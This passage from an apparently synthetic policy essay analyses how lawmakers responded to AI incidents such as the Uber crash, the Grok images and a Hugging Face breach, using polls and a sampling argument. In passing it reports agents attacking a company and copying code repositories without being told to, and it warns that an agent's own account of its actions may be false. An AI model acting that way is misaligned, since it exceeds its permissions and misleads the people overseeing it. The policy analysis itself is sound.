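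These early advantages often fade, and records can hurt the company that holds them. Cruise lost its permits partly because of video it had not shown to officials. Medsker and Virmani want systems to log an agent's actions as they happen, in a form nobody can alter, because the agent's own explanation may be false.

An existing law or draft best predicts the form a rule takes. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that only 12% of 1,000 Americans surveyed ranked the platform as most responsible for harmful political content made with AI. European regulators nevertheless investigated X over Grok's images because they already had laws about platforms. The survey covered a different country and a different kind of content, so the contrast is only suggestive. Strong opponents can also stop a draft from becoming law, as they did with the gun-show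 bills after Columbine and with SB 1047, which was vetoed.

### When the rule does not match the explanation

In the Uber and Grok cases, the official response did not match the kind of failure. One would expect misuse to lead to access rules, a careless product to deployment rules and a disobedient model to training rules. After the Uber crash, officials mainly blamed the driver, yet Arizona's governor also stopped the company's tests on public roads. In the Grok scandal, users meant to make the pictures, but the main new rule, the EU's ban, applies to the product.

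The Hugging Face breach is the most important exception. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, yet members of Congress mostly proposed liability and shutdown powers. Many of these proposals target the developer, as the explanation predicted, but it did not predict the kinds of measures lawmakers would propose.

Liability follows naturally once people decide that a company was careless. Justifying a limit on capability also requires showing that a careful company could not have trained and tested the same model safely. The breach did not show this, because many of OpenAI's mistakes had ordinary remedies. Like liability, a shutdown power does not limit the model's capability; it adds a way to turn the model off.

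Public opinion was probably not the main obstacle to a limit on capability. Before the breach, 54% of the Americans in Demand Progress's poll preferred more government oversight even if it meant slower AI progress, and 23% preferred faster progress. It is too early to treat the outcome as final, because Birkland allows about two years for a disaster's effects to appear and fewer than five months have passed.

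### Why these cases say little about mass deaths

The deadliest of the ten incidents in the table, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, killed eight people besides the attacker, while several others injured nobody. No government responded to any of the ten by limiting how capable a model may be. Even if these were a random sample of AI incidents, the true rate of such responses could still be as high as about 26%, because at that rate ten incidents in a row would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The sample is not random, and it is skewed in that OpenAI appears in three rows, most of the companies are American, and badly documented incidents are missing.

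The experiments do not show whom people would blame after a real AI disaster. Their stories are about fictional people and involve lost money or data, or a handful of deaths at most. Hou and colleagues gave one group articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but held users and companies about as responsible as before. Reading a warning is very different from living through a disaster, so this does not show that people would assign responsibility the same way after one.

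Thousands of deaths could also change what governments are willing to do. They might act before anyone had established the cause, or after the attack had destroyed the logs. A halt to training seems an excessive response to the copying of four code repositories, but it might not seem excessive after an epidemic. If a terrorist had used the model, people might be angriest at the terrorist and still decide that no company should train a model capable of giving such help. In the cases so far, lawmakers could leave the most capable models alone because they had less drastic remedies that plausibly matched the harm.
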